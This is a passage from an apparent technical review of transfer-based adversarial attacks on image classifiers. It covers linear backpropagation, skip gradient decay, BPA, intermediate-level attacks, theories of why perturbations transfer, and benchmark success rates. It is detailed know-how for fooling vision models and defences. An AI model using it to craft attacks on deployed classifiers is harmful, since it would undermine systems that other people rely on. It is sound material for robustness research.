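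Guo and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially verified", which seems fair. The number of ReLUs stayed constant during fine-tuning while transfer rose and fell, so linearity can't be the only factor. They also fine-tuned only the altered blocks, freezing the layers before them. Transfer improved at first but eventually fell below that of the original network, perhaps because freezing those layers reduced the network's capacity to learn.

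### Linear backpropagation

Removing more and more ReLUs does not keep improving transfer, because it eventually harms the surrogate's predictions, and a surrogate that predicts badly has gradients unlike those of an accurate victim. LinBP avoids this problem by ignoring chosen ReLUs only in the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions do not change.

For a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_d and logits z, ordinary backpropagation computes

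$$\nabla_x J = W_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 \cdots W_{d-1} D_{d-1} W_d \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial z}$$

Each D_i is a diagonal matrix that records which ReLUs in layer i were on. It has a 1 for every unit with a positive input and a 0 for every other unit, so no gradient passes through a ReLU that was off. LinBP drops these matrices from some layer k onwards:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x J = W_1 D_1 \cdots W_{k-1} D_{k-1} \, W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial z}$$

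For example, the function f = ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂) equals 2 at the point (2, −0.1). The second ReLU is off there, so the true gradient is (1, 0), and an attacker using it to raise f would leave x₂ unchanged. LinBP gives (1, 5). If the attacker raises x₂ by 0.3, it becomes 0.2, the second ReLU turns on, and f rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1. The true gradient does not reflect this increase because it describes only very small changes.

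LinBP's gradient is also inaccurate. It predicts a gain of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, because it ignores the part of the change needed to turn the unit on. It would also give (1, 5) if x₂ were −4, even though a small change in x₂ would then have no effect.

In the CIFAR-10 test, LinBP with I-FGSM fooled the three victim models 91.2% of the time. This nearly matched the fine-tuned network's best result, even though LinBP requires no training and the researchers chose when to stop fine-tuning by testing on the victims. LinBP also raised FGSM's success rate against the surrogate itself from 66.7% to 92.5%.

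### The skip gradient method

SGM instead builds on the observation that the gradient in a residual network can reach the pixels either through the residual modules or around them, along the skip connections. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent the gradient along different routes through the last three blocks of a ResNet-18 and tested the resulting images on VGG-19. Bypassing the last two residual modules raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%.

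SGM applies this idea less drastically by multiplying the gradient of each residual module by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. A block computes z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i), where f_{i+1} is its residual module, so its ordinary derivative is 1 + ∂f_{i+1}/∂z_i. The 1 comes from the skip connection. Across L blocks, the altered gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left( 1 + \gamma \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} \right) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

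Multiplying out this product gives one term for every possible path through the blocks, so three blocks give eight terms. With γ = 0.5, the path that bypasses all three modules keeps its full strength, paths through one module keep half, paths through two keep a quarter, and the path through all three keeps an eighth. SGM adds almost no computation because it needs only one extra multiplication at each module.

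Wu and colleagues used PGD, a close variant of I-FGSM, with ten steps and ε = 16. Against Inception-v3, SGM raised the success rate from 23.2% to 28.9% with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, from 26.6% to 44.8% with ResNet-152, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections. SGM also strengthened existing transfer attacks. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, adding it to DIM raised the success rate against Inception-v3 from 76.7% to 85.7%.

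"Skip Connections Matter," which introduced the skip gradient method (SGM), concludes that skip connections make transferable adversarial examples easier to produce, and suggests this is because the connections expose low-level information that different networks share. Its comparison between surrogates is weak evidence that skip connections help, because within each family the networks with more skip connections are also deeper. SGM's results could also support the linearity hypothesis, since skip connections are linear and a path that bypasses residual modules passes through fewer ReLUs.

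The best decay factor γ was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets, and depended more on the surrogate than on the victim. An attacker with two networks can therefore choose γ for one by using it to make adversarial images and testing them on the other. If γ is too small, the gradient loses much of the information about the image's class, and the adversarial images transfer less well.

### Why LinBP needs a rescaling factor

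LinBP can undo SGM's advantage in a residual network. Suppose a block's residual module contains two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, and D_i records which ReLU units were on. The block's ordinary derivative is 1 + W_i D_i W_{i+1}, and LinBP replaces it with 1 + W_i W_{i+1}. In later layers D_i may consist mostly of zeros, so removing it can greatly enlarge the module's part of the gradient. This shrinks the skip connection's share, which SGM aims to increase.

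Guo and colleagues therefore scale the module's part back to its original size:

$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i D_i W_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|_2}$$

If the module's part of the gradient has size 0.5 with the ReLU and 2 without it, α_i is 0.25. Multiplying by α_i returns the module's part to size 0.5, but its direction still reflects the units that were off. If every unit was on, α_i is 1 and the block's gradient is unchanged. LinBP changes the direction of the module's gradient, while SGM changes its size. An attacker can combine them by also multiplying the rescaled term by SGM's decay factor.

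### Results on ImageNet, alone and combined

Guo and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on five other networks. They ignored one ReLU in each of the surrogate's last eight blocks and ran I-FGSM, SGM and LinBP for 300 steps. These are the average success rates:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
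| SGM | 32.0% | 52.1% | 81.4% |
| TAP | 33.8% | 64.1% | 94.1% |
| ILA | 41.0% | 67.8% | 93.2% |
| LinBP | 46.2% | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| LinBP and SGM | 52.0% | 78.9% | 97.6% |
| LinBP and ILA | 54.2% | 83.6% | 98.5% |
| LinBP, ILA and SGM | 57.6% | 84.7% | 98.7% |

LinBP was the strongest single method at every budget, even though the researchers tried nine decay factors for SGM and reported the best result. They combined LinBP with ILA by using an adversarial image made with LinBP as ILA's guide. At ε = 0.1, most attacks in the table succeed more than 90% of the time, so the smaller budgets show the differences between them more clearly.

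Adding LinBP to input diversity (DI) with momentum also raised the average at ε = 0.03 from 33.5% to 52.9%. It helped the one-step attack, FGSM, much less, raising its average only from 26.2% to 28.6%.

In further tests in the same paper, LinBP's performance depended on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 4 pixel values, LinBP averaged 19.9% success, below ILA's 23.0%. The difference between surrogates was even larger for targeted attacks with a budget of 16 pixel values. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP raised average targeted success from 0.2% to 6.7%. With Inception-v3, the average reached only 0.3%, and success against Inception-v3 itself fell from almost 100% to 4.3%. Departing from the true gradient can evidently make a targeted attack fail even on the surrogate.

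### ILA as a more linear attack

In their supplement, Guo and colleagues suggest that ILA may also work by making the attack more linear. Split the surrogate into early layers h and later layers g. For a perturbation δ, an ordinary attack maximises the cross-entropy loss of

$$\text{softmax}\big(g(h(x + \delta))\big)$$

while ILA maximises

$$v \cdot \big(h(x + \delta) - h(x)\big)$$

where v is the guide, the hidden change that the first attack caused. Compared with the ordinary attack, ILA has removed g and replaced the softmax and cross-entropy with a weighted sum. Everything after the chosen layer is now linear. The activation attack of Inkawhich and colleagues likewise removes the later layers, but uses a quadratic loss.

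Guo and colleagues leave open whether this explains part of ILA's success. It probably does not explain all of that success, because ILA added eight points to LinBP at ε = 0.03 even though LinBP had already made the backward pass through the later blocks more linear.

### What the theory shows

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, asked whether there is a mathematical reason why LinBP's gradient can be better than the true gradient. They analysed a network with two layers of random weights and assumed that an optimal adversarial example x* exists. The attacker tries to reach x* by minimising the squared distance between the network's outputs at the current image x and at x*.

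With Θ as the angle between x and x*, and c as a positive constant, the average gradients over the random weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\nabla}_x J] = c\,(x - x^{*}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x J] = c\,(x - x^{*}) + \frac{c}{\pi}\left(\Theta x^{*} - \frac{\|x^{*}\|}{\|x\|} \sin\Theta \; x\right)$$

The first is LinBP's gradient and the second is the true one. Since the attacker is minimising, each step goes against the gradient, and on average LinBP's steps point directly at x*. The true gradient has an extra term that usually turns the step away from that direction. This term appears because some ReLUs that are on at x* are off at x, so the true gradient does not pass through them. The second variable in the earlier example was cut off in the same way.

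Li and colleagues proved that, if the steps are small enough, LinBP's image is on average at least as close to x* as the ordinary attack's image after the same number of steps. LinBP kept its advantage when they scaled both attacks' gradients to the same size, so its faster progress was not due only to its larger gradients, which were about 1.6 times the size of the ordinary attack's in their simulation.

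These results concern attacks on the surrogate itself, and the theorem does not show that the images transfer. It also assumes random weights and steps that follow the gradient instead of its sign. Tests on trained CIFAR-10 networks still agree with it. With five steps of I-FGSM and ε = 0.05, LinBP raised white-box success against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 97.8%. With 500 steps, the attack reached 100% with either gradient.

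LinBP can therefore improve transfer without reducing success on the surrogate, as DI did. In some networks, its gradient predicts the effect of a large step better than the ordinary gradient does.

### BPA and the gradients lost in max-pooling

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, explain LinBP's success differently. They argue that an attack transfers worse when layers block part of the gradient. ReLUs do this, and so do max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. With 2 by 2 windows, only one of the four positions receives any gradient in the backward pass.

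To test this, they added more zeros to the gradient at one point in a ResNet-50, and transfer fell slowly. Blocking half of the gradient at random lowered success against DenseNet from 51.3% to 49.5%, and blocking 90% lowered it to 39.8%. They then did the opposite and replaced zeros with ones at random. For ReLUs, success against DenseNet rose to 60.7% when they replaced half the zeros and stayed at about that level when they replaced them all, as LinBP does. For max-pooling, replacing a few zeros helped, but replacing all of them lowered success against every undefended victim.

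Their backward propagation attack (BPA) therefore restores gradients selectively. For each ReLU with input z, it uses the derivative of a smoother function called SiLU:

$$\sigma(z)\big(1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

BPA passes a substantial gradient through a unit whose input is just below zero, but almost none through one whose input is far below zero. In the earlier example, LinBP gave the second variable a gradient of 5 whether its value was −0.1 or −4. BPA gives it about 2.3 at −0.1 and −0.3 at −4.

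For max-pooling, BPA shares the gradient among the values in each window according to a softmax:

$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}$$

Here z_j is one value in the window w, and a larger t gives more of the gradient to the largest value. With t = 10, which Wang and colleagues use for ResNet-50, in a window holding 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the first value gets about 73% of the gradient and the second gets 27%. Ordinary backpropagation gives the first value all of it, even though a small perturbation could make the second value the largest.

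Testing the two changes separately shows which one matters more. These averages cover nine victims, three of them adversarially trained, for images made on ResNet-50 with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8 pixel values:

| Backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% |
| SGM | 26.3% |
| LinBP | 29.3% |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7% |
| BPA, ReLUs only | 31.0% |
| BPA, both changes | 37.1% |
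| BPA and SGM | 44.5% |

BPA beats LinBP by 7.8 points, but only 1.7 of those come from how it treats ReLUs. The rest come from how it treats ResNet-50's single max-pooling layer. Wang and colleagues argue that making a network as linear as possible is not optimal. The random replacement test on max-pooling supports this, but the evidence from ReLUs is weak. The comparison may also understate SGM's performance, because Wang and colleagues set its decay factor to 0.5, while Wu and colleagues had found that 0.2 works better for ResNets.

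Max-pooling may also explain a large difference between surrogates. With VGG-19 on ImageNet, LinBP raised PGD's average only from 14.1% to 15.0%, while BPA raised it to 29.3%. VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers, and LinBP changes none of them. Guo and colleagues saw much larger gains from LinBP with a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, but they also ran their attack for 100 steps instead of ten.

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues measured how much the loss rises after a small step along each gradient. BPA scored 240.5 and ordinary backpropagation 149.2. But the step was proportional to the gradient's length, so a longer gradient could score higher without pointing in a better direction. Their results for combining BPA with DIM and with TI also need caution, because the two combinations have identical figures on all nine victim models, which must be a copying error.

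The idea that lost gradients harm transfer is also hard to reconcile with SGM, which improves transfer by shrinking part of the gradient. Transfer evidently depends on which parts of the gradient the attacker keeps, as well as how much. BPA and SGM probably correct different faults, since they did better together than either did alone.

### Editing gradients in transformers

LinBP and BPA do not carry over directly to vision transformers, which normally use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and have no max-pooling. SGM does carry over because transformers also have skip connections. Each transformer block contains an attention module A, which links the image's patches, and a small multilayer network M. Each has its own skip connection. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, apply the decay factor to both:

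$$\left(1 + \gamma \frac{\partial M}{\partial z'}\right)\left(1 + \gamma \frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right) = 1 + \gamma \frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + \gamma \frac{\partial M}{\partial z'} + \gamma^2 \frac{\partial M}{\partial z'} \frac{\partial A}{\partial z}$$

Here z is the block's input and z′ is the input to M. As in a ResNet, the gradient shrinks more on paths that pass through more modules.

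With the transformer ViT-B as the surrogate and ε = 16, SGM raised PGD's success from 16.3% to 21.0% against VGG-16 and from 17.1% to 22.7% against ConViT-B, another transformer. It added 6 to 11 points to SIA, an input transformation attack that alters blocks of the image separately, but only 0.3 to 4.4 points to token gradient regularisation (TGR). TGR already edits the gradient inside the transformer, so SGM may have some of the same effect.

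The same researchers extended SGM to Inception-v3, which has no skip connections but splits each block into parallel branches of different lengths. They applied the decay factor once for every convolutional layer on a branch, so the shortest branches contribute most to the gradient. The attack's success rate against VGG-16 rose from 29.7% to 45.4%. The method can therefore work without skip connections, and seems to work more generally by favouring short paths.

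Their theoretical explanation assumes that a perturbation transfers better when it moves an image away from the kind of data networks were trained on. For a simple residual model with two inputs, they prove that some decay factor below 1 aligns the gradient with that direction at least as well as no decay does. The proof requires restrictive conditions on the residual module, and it does not determine which factor to use or how much transfer will improve.

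Other methods work only on transformers. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested several of them with a ViT surrogate and ε = 16:

| Method | What it changes | ResNet-50 | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNAPA | Ignores the gradient through the attention branch and drops random patches of the perturbation | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| VDC | Adds virtual connections that carry gradients back from deeper blocks | 51.6% | 73.8% |
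| TGR | Scales the gradient and masks its most extreme values | 57.9% | 75.1% |
| ATT | Adapts the gradient's scale in each layer and discards some patches | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| FPR | Varies the attention maps in the forward pass and weakens gradients in the backward pass | 56.6% | 71.0% |
| LL2S | Varies the surrogate's attention and other components | 76.8% | 92.7% |

Most of these methods weaken or remove part of the gradient, as SGM does, while VDC adds to it. The table has no row for an unedited gradient, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much each improves on that baseline. LL2S, the most successful by a wide margin, relies mainly on varying the surrogate itself, for example by making attention sparser and rearranging the attention heads (the parallel units within each attention module).

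## Why adversarial examples transfer, and what these methods change

Random resizing, blurring, hidden-layer objectives and edited gradients all raise transfer, but they all depend on different networks having weaknesses in common. Researchers have traced these weaknesses to the training data, the boundaries between labels and the networks' gradients. Other researchers have asked why some attacks find the shared weaknesses while others find only flaws specific to the surrogate.

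### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to alter. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ:

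$$\mathbb{E}[y \, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats could meet the first condition and fail the second. Training rewards accuracy alone, so networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same fragile features. A perturbation that reverses those features in one network should then fool the others.

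To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images until a standard network gave each one a chosen label, then relabelled the images to match. The new labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the chosen labels were random, and 43.7% when all images in a class received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

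The researchers also trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images, as the explanation predicts.

Some adversarial examples do not use shared features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran. They made images that fooled one network but did not change the predictions of identically trained networks. A new network trained on these images learned nothing useful, and its accuracy was 7.8% or 11.3%, depending on how the researchers chose the labels.

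Crawford and colleagues then measured how common such examples are in ordinary attacks. They compared how four retrained copies of the network responded to the original and altered images, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the typical difference between real images of the two classes. With a budget of 3 pixel values, about 40% of successful examples scored below 0.1. With a budget of 8, only 0.2% did, which means the attack nearly always changed something that the other copies also relied on.

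That result makes weak transfer between architectures harder to explain. In the perturbation decay tests, I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 about four times as often as they fooled the transformer ViT-B. Perhaps transformers rely on different fragile features, but the explanation does not predict which architectures will share them or show why two attacks on the same surrogate can transfer so differently.

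Networks can share features without storing them in the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a network w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a hidden representation and w the final weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any perturbation of the image transfers perfectly. Adding a change δ directly to the hidden representation is different:

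$$\text{effect on the first network} = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{effect on the second} = w \cdot Q\delta$$

If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. With 512 hidden features, it averages only about 3.5% of the first effect's size. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where perturbations of the image transferred well between networks but perturbations added to a hidden layer mostly did not. ILA avoids this problem because it uses the hidden layer only to choose a perturbation of the image.

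### Boundaries that lie close together

A geometric explanation starts from the boundaries where a network's label changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far an image can move in a direction d before model f changes its label, and how much that distance differs between two models:

$$D_d(f, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x + \epsilon d) \ne f(x)\}, \qquad \text{gap} = |D_d(f_1, x) - D_d(f_2, x)|$$

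For most pairs of models trained on handwritten digits, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. An attack that goes well past the surrogate's boundary should therefore cross the victim's too. In one test with an adversarially trained victim, the average distance to the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.63, while the perturbation was 5 long.

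By the same reasoning, attacks that stop just past the decision boundary should transfer badly. In the ILA tests, images made with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool rarely fooled other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fooled both networks in a pair. Each perturbation had to point partly along the surrogate's gradient. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, so a minimum cosine of 0.2, for example, allows 25. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such perturbations per image on the surrogate, of which 25 transferred. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which about 2 transferred. The adversarial region that two networks share can evidently have far fewer dimensions in some architectures.

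Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five ImageNet networks assigned around one photograph. The networks' decision boundaries lined up well, but the labels beyond them differed more. When two networks both misclassified an adversarial image generated using VGG-16, they agreed on the wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. This is far more often than chance would predict with 999 wrong labels available, but the networks still usually disagreed, which helps explain why targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones.

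*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses the objection that models with similar boundaries should also give the same labels. It responds that an individual adversarial example transfers exactly when the perturbation carries it across one of the victim model's decision boundaries. This is true by definition, so it does not explain why the victim has a boundary there.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that transfer must occur under certain conditions. For two classes, let m be half the difference between their average images. The attacker shifts each image towards the other class:

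$$r = -\epsilon \, y \, \frac{m}{\|m\|}$$

The theorem covers models that apply a linear classifier to features. It guarantees that the shift fools such a model at least some of the time if two conditions hold. The classifier's weights must point roughly along the difference between the classes' average features, and the shift must move the features mostly in that direction. On the digits 3 and 7, a shift of length 4 lowered a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Only the convolutional network did not meet the theorem's conditions.

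They also made transfer fail by changing two central pixels so that their values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels to tell the digits apart, but a linear model cannot. Both models remained vulnerable, but perturbations that fooled one did not transfer to the other. Without this change, more than 60% had transferred. Models may therefore have nearby boundaries because they learn similar features.

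### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the gain from a transferred attack when the victim's loss is roughly linear. If ĝ is the surrogate's gradient at the original image, g is the victim's, and the perturbation has length ε, the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \epsilon \, \|g\|_2$$

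The right-hand side is the gain from a white-box attack. The transfer attack gains less as the angle θ between the gradients grows. For example, if the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the victim's is (8, 6), a step of length 1 along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by 9.6, compared with 10 for a white-box step.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on digits and Android malware, using linear models, small neural networks and other classifiers. Attacks transferred better when the gradients of the surrogate and target were more closely aligned. Surrogates also worked better when their loss at a given point varied less from one training set to another. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model simpler, reduced this variation.

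Large networks fit the formula less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, yet many untargeted adversarial images transferred. A small cosine between gradients may be enough, because tiny contributions from many pixels add up. With a cosine of 0.05, the attacker would still get a twentieth of the white-box gain. But the linear approximation may not hold at the usual perturbation budgets, which are fairly large.

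The formula also depends only on the two models, so it cannot explain why different attacks on the same surrogate give different results. Explaining those differences requires replacing ĝ with the direction each attack takes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted a theorem that combines gradient alignment with smoothness, which they measure by how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. The theorem gives a minimum probability of transfer. One of the terms it subtracts is

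$$\frac{\epsilon (1 - \alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} \sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

Here 1 − α is the success rate on the surrogate, c_G depends partly on the victim's smoothness, and S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients for any image in the data. When the gradients are nearly perpendicular, the square root is at least about 1.4, so the lower bound is negative and uninformative unless the fraction multiplying the root is small. The theorem identifies factors that affect transfer but does not predict success rates for networks with nearly perpendicular gradients.

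### Overfitting and flat peaks

If an attack can overfit to its surrogate, extra steps should eventually hurt transfer, and averaging over inputs or models should help. Tests of I-FGSM, input diversity and ensembles showed both effects. Crawford and colleagues' non-transferable images offer a more direct test. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of them reverted to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label.

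An attacker who computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of an image should be less likely to produce examples that fool only one network. The evidence for this is indirect, because the surrogate was trained with the same transformations and the other networks shared its architecture. The attacker also cannot learn how a very different architecture would respond by averaging over copies of an image.

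The comparison with training has limits. Zhang and colleagues found that training the surrogate with mixup, which blends images, or with any of three other forms of augmentation generally made its adversarial examples transfer worse. Yet Admix improves transfer by mixing images during the attack. The augmentations that produced the surrogates most accurate on new photographs gave the worst transfer, so generalising to new images does not imply generalising to new models.

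Overfitting can be explained more specifically by how flat the loss surface is around the adversarial example. Suppose the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's. Along one direction, a sharp peak has loss 10 − 50s² at distance s from its top, while a lower, flatter peak has loss 8 − 2s². An attacker who sees only the surrogate would choose the sharp peak. If the victim's surface is shifted by 0.3, the sharp peak gives a loss of 5.5 and the flat one 7.8. If the shift is only 0.1, the sharp peak still gives the higher loss, 9.5 compared with 8.0.

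Attackers therefore need loss peaks that are both high and flat, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) also describes the difficulty of finding them. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for flat regions by optimising the image under the small change that most weakens the attack.

In Crawford and colleagues' plots, non-transferable examples sat in much sharper regions than ordinary ones, which supports this account. The theory is less developed. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduces an attack of this kind, acknowledges that the link between flatness and transfer lacked theoretical analysis. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* later related transfer to both flatness and the difference between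 the surrogate and victim models.

Flatness alone does not make adversarial examples transfer equally well across architectures. In tests reported in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), RAP fooled a MobileNet 89.1% of the time but the transformer ViT-B/16 only 23.7%. A flat peak helps when the victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's, but it may not help when their shapes differ. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether flatness improves transfer.

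### Testing the explanations by changing the surrogate

Researchers can tell some of these explanations apart by keeping the attack fixed and training the surrogate differently. They have long observed that attacks often transfer better from a surrogate whose training stopped early. A common explanation was that networks learn robust features first and fragile, less transferable ones later.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this explanation by training surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile features. Transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked at similar times and then declined. If the explanation were right, longer training should have improved transfer from the surrogates that could learn only fragile features.

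With the original images, the peaks came just after the researchers lowered the learning rate, when the loss became less sensitive to small changes in the surrogate's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that reduces this sensitivity directly, beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. These results count against a claim about the order in which networks learn features, but not against the idea that networks share features.

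It also concerns flatness in the surrogate's weights, whereas RAP optimizes for flatness around the image. Gubri and colleagues got their best results by combining SAM and RAP, which suggests that the two kinds of flatness help in different ways.

Crawford and colleagues found that, with a budget of 3 pixel values, SAM reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. It did not increase the perturbation needed to change shared features. SAM therefore seems to remove weaknesses peculiar to one network and leave the shared ones, so an attack on a surrogate trained with SAM has fewer ways to overfit.

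Adversarial training has a less consistent effect on transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that training a surrogate on slightly perturbed images improved transfer, while training on strongly perturbed ones reduced it. They attribute this to two opposing effects of stronger perturbations: the surrogate became steadily smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients became less like those of ordinary victim models, which hurts it.

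Later results conflict on whether strongly robust surrogates help transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) concludes that adversarially trained surrogates produce widely transferable examples because they rely on whole objects instead of local textures. But *RobustBlack* found that robust surrogates were a disadvantage against ordinary victim models. Differences in the strength of adversarial training may explain some of the disagreement, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

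The similarity between surrogate and victim can affect transfer more than the choice of attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was consistently positive between robust classifiers, but close to zero when either classifier was ordinary. Among robust classifiers, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, the strongest transfer attack in the study. Elaborate attacks may be most useful when the surrogate and victim have less in common.

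### What each technique changes

Input diversity fits the overfitting explanation best, since extra steps helped it but hurt plain I-FGSM. It also fits the flatness explanation, because averaging the loss over slightly different copies penalises sharp peaks. In the numerical example, averaging over shifts with a typical size of 0.3 would favour the flat peak. OPS makes this connection more direct by adding noise to its copies.

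Overfitting and flatness, as general explanations of transfer, don't account well for the translation-invariant attack. If blurring the gradient mainly reduced overfitting, it should help against most victims, but on average it made almost no difference to transfer between most pairs of ordinary networks. Shared features better explain its large gains against early adversarially trained networks, if those networks kept the low-frequency weaknesses of ordinary ones. In terms of gradients, blurring would help when it turns the perturbation towards directions the victim is sensitive to.

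The boundary explanation accounts for why the size of the hidden change matters in the intermediate-level attack (ILA). A larger change can carry an image further past the surrogate's boundary, and so past a nearby boundary in the victim. This agrees with the ILA++ test, in which a good direction helped little without a large hidden change. But ILA also made some images slightly less effective on the surrogate, so it does more than push them further across the surrogate's boundary. ILA's guide and the weights in FIA and NAA also fit the shared-features explanation, since they are meant to select changes that affect other networks.

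Gradient alignment is the easiest way to understand linear backpropagation and the skip gradient method. Both change the direction of each step, and they should transfer better if the new direction is closer to one that raises the victim's loss. The linearity hypothesis gives a reason to expect this closer alignment from linear backpropagation. Overfitting explains linear backpropagation less well, because the method also raised success on the surrogate in untargeted attacks with few steps. A direct test would compare the modified gradient with the victim's true gradient throughout the attack.

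The gap between convolutional networks and transformers remains under several of these techniques. Even with perturbation decay, images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 more than three times as often as they fooled ViT-B. Better use of one surrogate's gradients helps against both kinds of victim, but it probably cannot make up for a lack of shared weaknesses between surrogate and victim. Training may contribute to the gap as well as architecture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training transformers limits how well adversarial examples made on them transfer.

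## How the methods compare under the same test conditions

The original papers used different surrogates, budgets and numbers of steps, so their published success rates are not comparable. Several groups have since rerun many attacks under one protocol. The newest of these benchmarks, published by Wang and colleagues in February 2026, covers more than a hundred attacks.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation limit of ε = 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6 pixel values. The surrogate was ResNet-50 in most tests. They tested the adversarial images on ResNet-50 itself and on seven other undefended networks: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. They also tested five defences: an adversarially trained network, the guided denoiser (HGD), randomised smoothing, and two methods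 that clean the image first, NRP and DiffPure. Most attacks ran on top of MI-FGSM, so it is the baseline for comparison.

| Attack | All 13 models | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| TIM (TI with momentum) | 38.8% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| ILA | 39.4% | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 47.2% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 48.5% | 33.2% |
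| DIM | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| BPA | 66.5% | 72.6% | 51.9% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

The averages over all 13 models include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools almost every time. Including it can add as much as 7.7 points to an attack's average without measuring transfer, and it favours attacks that overfit to the surrogate. For example, one-step FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. Without the surrogate, they average 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of 7 points.

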